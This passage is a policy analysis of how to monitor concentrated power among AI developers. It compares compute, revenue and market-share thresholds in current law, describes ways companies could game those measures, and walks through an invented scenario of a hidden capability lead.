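No measure rates well on all four criteria. Capability leads give the earliest warning, but the companies being monitored hold the data. Market share has the best data but warns late. The removal test and the authority inventory have no poor ratings, but each covers only one relationship or system at a time, so applying them across a whole government could take hundreds of studies. A monitor could use measures that take little work, such as compute, to decide where to carry out the ones that take more.

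### Triggers already in law

Several laws and guidelines already attach consequences to numbers, though their authors were mostly concerned with safety or competition.

| Rule | Number | What it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ training operations; for the strictest duties, also more than $500 million in revenue the year before | Dangerous capability, and the means to manage it |
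| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Capability that could pose a systemic risk |
| EU Digital Markets Act | €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover or €75 billion in market value, plus 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU | A lasting position between businesses and their customers |
| US merger guidelines | A Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) above 1,800 after the merger and a rise of more than 100 | Lost competition |

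The American compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs misses models that reach high capability with less compute. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fall below it. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said reliance on this threshold had left an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently, though it can't see its rivals' figures.

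The revenue test has a different weakness, which is that it can be slow to identify a large developer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York first defined large developers by compute and then switched to the $500 million revenue test. Accountants audit revenue, so it is harder to dispute than a count of operations. But a developer with revenue of $400 million in 2027 and $6 billion in 2028 would not count as large until January 2029. Growth on that scale is possible, since Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in a year.

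A company can also meet both tests and be of little concern. A bank with billions in revenue might use 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a badly designed model that is weaker than free alternatives. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) acknowledges that some high-compute models pose minimal concerns and some low-compute models pose significant risks.

A larger problem for monitoring power is that the state laws are meant to prevent catastrophes. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A developer could make a government dependent on its models without injuring anyone or damaging property. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

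The EU's lower threshold covers more models, and the total will grow as chips get cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. If a regulator has the staff to study only 20 models closely, most of them will get little attention. One alternative is a relative threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. This would keep the focus on the largest models, but a developer could fall out of scope because a rival trained a bigger one.

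Even a low threshold can miss a model that was trained on another model's answers. When governments first chose these numbers, the initial stage of training used 90% to 99% of the compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now also use compute to generate training data and to teach small models to imitate large ones, and the rules often don't count this compute. Suppose a large model uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations to generate training data for a small one, whose own training takes 5 × 10²⁴. The small model exceeds the EU threshold only if the count includes the operations used to generate its data.

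*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* defends compute thresholds as one of the best options available for finding models that deserve further scrutiny. That argument is fair for a first filter, since the only consequence of wrongly flagging a model is an unnecessary review, but it doesn't apply to models that the filter misses.

The Digital Markets Act's numerical thresholds can miss important suppliers, such as Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Slaughter and May's *Digital Markets Act* notes that neither service meets the thresholds, so the European Commission had to investigate them under a qualitative test. It opened the investigations in November 2025 and reached the preliminary view in June 2026 that both should be *gatekeepers*, companies with extra duties under the act. 钛媒体's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人* reports that its reasons included high switching costs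 and the importance of AI tools in companies' choice of cloud. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) reports that the decision was still in draft in October. Once designated, the companies would have six months to comply. Even on that timetable, the process would take about 18 months; by comparison, OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025.

The European Commission's annual report on the act describes several services that met the same thresholds in 2025 but were not important gateways. That year the Commission also removed a service from the list for the first time, Meta's Marketplace, which no longer met the thresholds. Meta had asked for the removal in March 2024.

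American merger law applies only to deals. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) says that the 2023 guidelines, which lowered the concentration thresholds, still shape reviews. The Trump administration kept them, The Global Legal Post reports. If Anthropic and SpaceXAI merged, the HHI for compute among the five leading American developers would rise by 2 × 19.4 × 10.0 = 388 points, to about 2,600. Both the rise and the total would be well past the guidelines' limits. If shares were measured against all the world's working AI chips, the rise would be about 56 points, and the merger would pass.

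If Anthropic instead tripled its share by building data centres, the guidelines would not apply because there would be no merger. Regulators can also miss small deals, because companies must generally report a deal in advance only if it is worth at least $133.9 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *2026 HSR Merger Notification Thresholds & Fees Announced* (2026).

The guidelines can also count against a merger that would weaken a dominant company. Suppose one developer has 60% of a market, and two rivals with 8% and 7% want to merge to compete with it. The HHI is far above 1,800 and would rise by 2 × 8 × 7 = 112, so regulators following the guidelines would presume harm until the companies showed otherwise.

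### How measures decay

A measure tends to become less informative once it has consequences, because people start trying to influence the number itself. Economists call this Goodhart's law. An AI developer could influence a measure of its power in at least three ways.

A developer with $900 million in revenue could get under the $500 million threshold by splitting into two companies with $450 million each. To prevent this, New York and California also count the revenue of affiliates. But New York defines affiliates by control, and a large investor can have a lot of influence without control, as Microsoft had over OpenAI. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* describes California's rule as "potentially including major investors", so lawyers may argue for years about which investors count as affiliates.

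Splitting the training between companies is harder. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and another buys it and adds 8 × 10²⁵ more, New York counts both, for a total of 1.6 × 10²⁶. But the buyer has to find out how many operations the seller used, and developers usually keep that secret.

A developer could also rent chips instead of owning them, so any count by owner would understate the compute it uses. Counts by user can be evaded too. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers publish what share of their compute goes to making models more capable. Two of the evasions that worry them most are using another company's compute and classifying capability research as something else.

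Suppose a developer with a million chips uses 640,000 of them for such research and promises to cut the share to 20%. It moves 440,000 chips' worth of experiments to a partner and uses the freed chips to serve customers. Its own report now shows 20%, but its research still uses 640,000 chips.

The third method is to keep the best model internal. New York requires a public report when a developer *deploys* a model, which means making it available to someone outside the company, so a developer that uses a model only for its own research doesn't have to publish one. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) recounts that AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, held back the answering machine and the speakerphone for fear of damaging its business. The public learned of this only after an antitrust settlement in 1956 forced the company to license its patents. AT&T gained little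 from those inventions while it held them back, but an AI developer can use a hidden model to build the next one.

A monitor should prefer measures that a developer can most easily lower by giving up power. For example, if a monitor measures how much a ministry depends on a developer's software, the developer can lower its score by making the software easy to replace, which reduces the dependence itself. Chip ownership is a bad measure because a developer can quickly lower its score by selling its chips to a cloud company and renting them back, which leaves it with the same computing power.

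Random checks also make it riskier for developers to game a measure. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that a developer has classified as unrelated to capabilities, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. If 10% of that compute is mislabelled, the sample has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one mislabelled project. If only 2% is mislabelled, the chance is 45%. The check works best against large evasions, provided that readers can recognise a mislabelled project from its description.

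### Who holds the missing data

| Holder | What it knows | What could release the data |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Internal test results, use of compute, agents' logs | State safety laws, securities filings, audits |
| Cloud companies | Which customer uses which chips, and on what terms | Merger reviews and competition inquiries |
| Chip sellers | Deliveries and orders | Company accounts, partly |
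| Outside evaluators | What developers let them see | Their agreements with developers |

Chip sellers may not know who will run their chips because, as Epoch AI explains, their immediate customer may be a company that assembles servers. Epoch AI's own estimates rely heavily on the public parts of industry analysts' research, so a monitor that can pay for the full versions could improve on them. Neither state's safety law requires cloud companies or chip sellers to report who uses their chips.

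The New York and California laws both give officials some information about internal models. Large developers in New York must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another agreed schedule. In California, the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts them from public records requests (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). An earlier version of the California bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement.

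California also protects employees who report a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. This protection might not cover an employee who reported that a ministry could no longer work without the developer, because dependence alone is neither a breach nor such a danger.

New York's ownership disclosure rules take effect on 1 January 2027 and will reveal least about publicly traded developers. A private developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, but a publicly traded one need only name owners of 50% or more, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the general vote through a share with no claim on profits. Whether they would be named depends on whether the law counts votes as an "interest". The penalty for failing to correct false information is $1,000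 a day, a negligible amount for a large developer.

In a securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its internal threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. In the published safety document for its newest model, dated the day before, the company said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the safety document concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's direction. A monitor who read only the documents about models would have missed the warning in the filing.

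Dean and Larsen want reports on compute every two weeks, checked by an outside auditor and eventually included in financial disclosures, where false statements have legal consequences. Anthropic has proposed disclosing how much of its AI research is done by AI and how well it oversees its agents. It also plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. These plans are voluntary, and the company has already dropped a plan for an outside check on its use of compute.

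Redaction rules determine how much of this reaches the public. METR kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted its report and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. New York requires developers to describe and justify redactions in their public documents, as far as secrecy permits, and to keep the full text for five years. A monitor with the power to demand the full text could later check whether the redactions hid a growing lead.

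### A lead that market share doesn't show

Suppose a developer trains a model that speeds up its research, and releases only a weaker version. It uses this advantage to raise money and rent more compute. It then wins contracts to run AI agents for several ministries. The figures below are invented.

| Month | Closest rival's lag behind its internal model | Share of leading developers' compute | Time ministries would need to replace it | Market share |
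|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 months | 20% | 1 month | 20% |
| 6 | 9 months | 21% | 1 month | 20% |
| 12 | 12 months | 33% | 2 months | 21% |
| 18 | 14 months | 36% | 8 months | 21% |
| 24 | 15 months | 38% | 14 months | 22% |

Market share barely changes because the developer uses most of its extra compute for research, and the ministries' contracts are small compared with its other sales. Suppose the monitor investigates when a lag or a replacement time exceeds six months, or when a share of compute or sales exceeds 30%.

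The capability lead is the first measure to raise an alarm, by month 6, but only someone with access to the internal model would see it. Analysts who compare released models would still find a lag of about three months. New York's office might receive a summary that mentions the internal model, but only to the extent that the developer thinks the model adds to catastrophic risk.

Compute comes next, by month 12. Counting chips by owner would miss the change, because cloud companies own the new chips. Counting by user would catch it, though perhaps some months late, because outside researchers have to wait for disclosures.

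Around month 15, the ministries let the developer's agents approve payments and draft regulations. An authority inventory would record the new permissions immediately, but replacement time does not exceed six months until month 18, after the ministries have reassigned the staff who used to do the work.

By month 24, officials have shelved a rule that they expect the developer to oppose. A record of disputes would not show this, because no dispute took place. The merger guidelines do not apply, because the developer has not bought another company. The developer passed the 10²⁶ threshold years ago, and passing it again with each new model adds no information. An index of voting power has not changed, although it would help identify who inside the company now benefits.

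The early alarms are also the most ambiguous. A capability lead and a large share of compute are bases of power, but a rival might still catch up. Replacement time is closer to power itself, because it measures what the developer could make the ministries lose. But waiting for replacement time to rise makes it harder to respond. In month 12, the monitor could recommend that the ministries keep a second supplier ready, at little cost. By month 24, switching would take more than a year, and the officials who would have to order it depend on the developer for their daily work. Corrigan similarly warns that waiting too long in competition policy risks entrenching the companies already in the lead.

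Which measures change first depends on how power becomes concentrated. If a government chose a national champion and gave it contracts before it had good models, the authority inventory and the removal test results would change first and the capability lead last, if at all. Monitoring only capability leads would miss this route, so a budget for three measures would be better spent on capability, compute by user and replacement time than on three different tests of capability.

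### The case against close monitoring

Most alarms would probably be false, because entrenched power is rare and leads are common. Suppose a monitor makes 1,000 yearly assessments of developers, and in 10 of them the developer is on its way to entrenched power. An alarm that detects 90% of those cases and goes off wrongly in 10% of the others would produce 9 true alarms and 99 false ones. Requiring two alarms with unrelated errors would leave about 8 true cases and 10 false ones. Compute and capability are related, though, so requiring an alarm from each would help less.

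The usual approach is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. One alarm might lead to a request for data, while restrictions might require several alarms together. This limits the harm from false alarms, but it also gives a fast-moving developer more time before restrictions apply.

Monitoring can also strengthen the state, which may be the greater danger. A government that knows every developer's capabilities, chips and weak points can tell where to apply pressure. The US government had excluded Anthropic from its work before a court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. Stead and Hobbs include governments among the actors that could use AI to overcome checks on their power, for example through mass surveillance or a coup.

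Supporters of monitoring can answer that the monitor should be independent of the agencies that buy AI, should report to courts and legislators, and should apply the same measures to governments. A monitor that examined only developers, and not the ministries using their models, would miss half of the scenario above. Current law doesn't require all of these safeguards. New York's office may pass confidential reports to other government bodies at its discretion, and the public has no right to see what it passes on.

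Some critics doubt that monitoring compute can work at all. backslashN argues that if leading models need less compute than people assumed, unmonitored groups of chips could soon be enough to train dangerous ones. This is a serious problem for treaties meant to stop anyone from training such a model, but it matters less for monitoring concentration, because a developer still needs a great many chips to run its models for governments and millions of customers.

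Finally, a monitor's files would be worth stealing, because details of how one developer got ahead could help its rivals or a foreign state. A leak might even reduce concentration by helping others catch up, but it would also spread dangerous capabilities and speed up the AI race.

Evaluators can limit the risk of helping competitors by working on the developer's premises and publishing ranges instead of methods. A finding such as "The closest rival is six to twelve months behind" helps a regulator much more than it helps a competitor. Developers may also overstate how much openness would hurt them. McCandlish acknowledged that revealing Anthropic's training compute had a competitive downside, but he judged the matter too important to keep secret. He revealed it only after the models were on sale, though, and a monitor would need the figures sooner.
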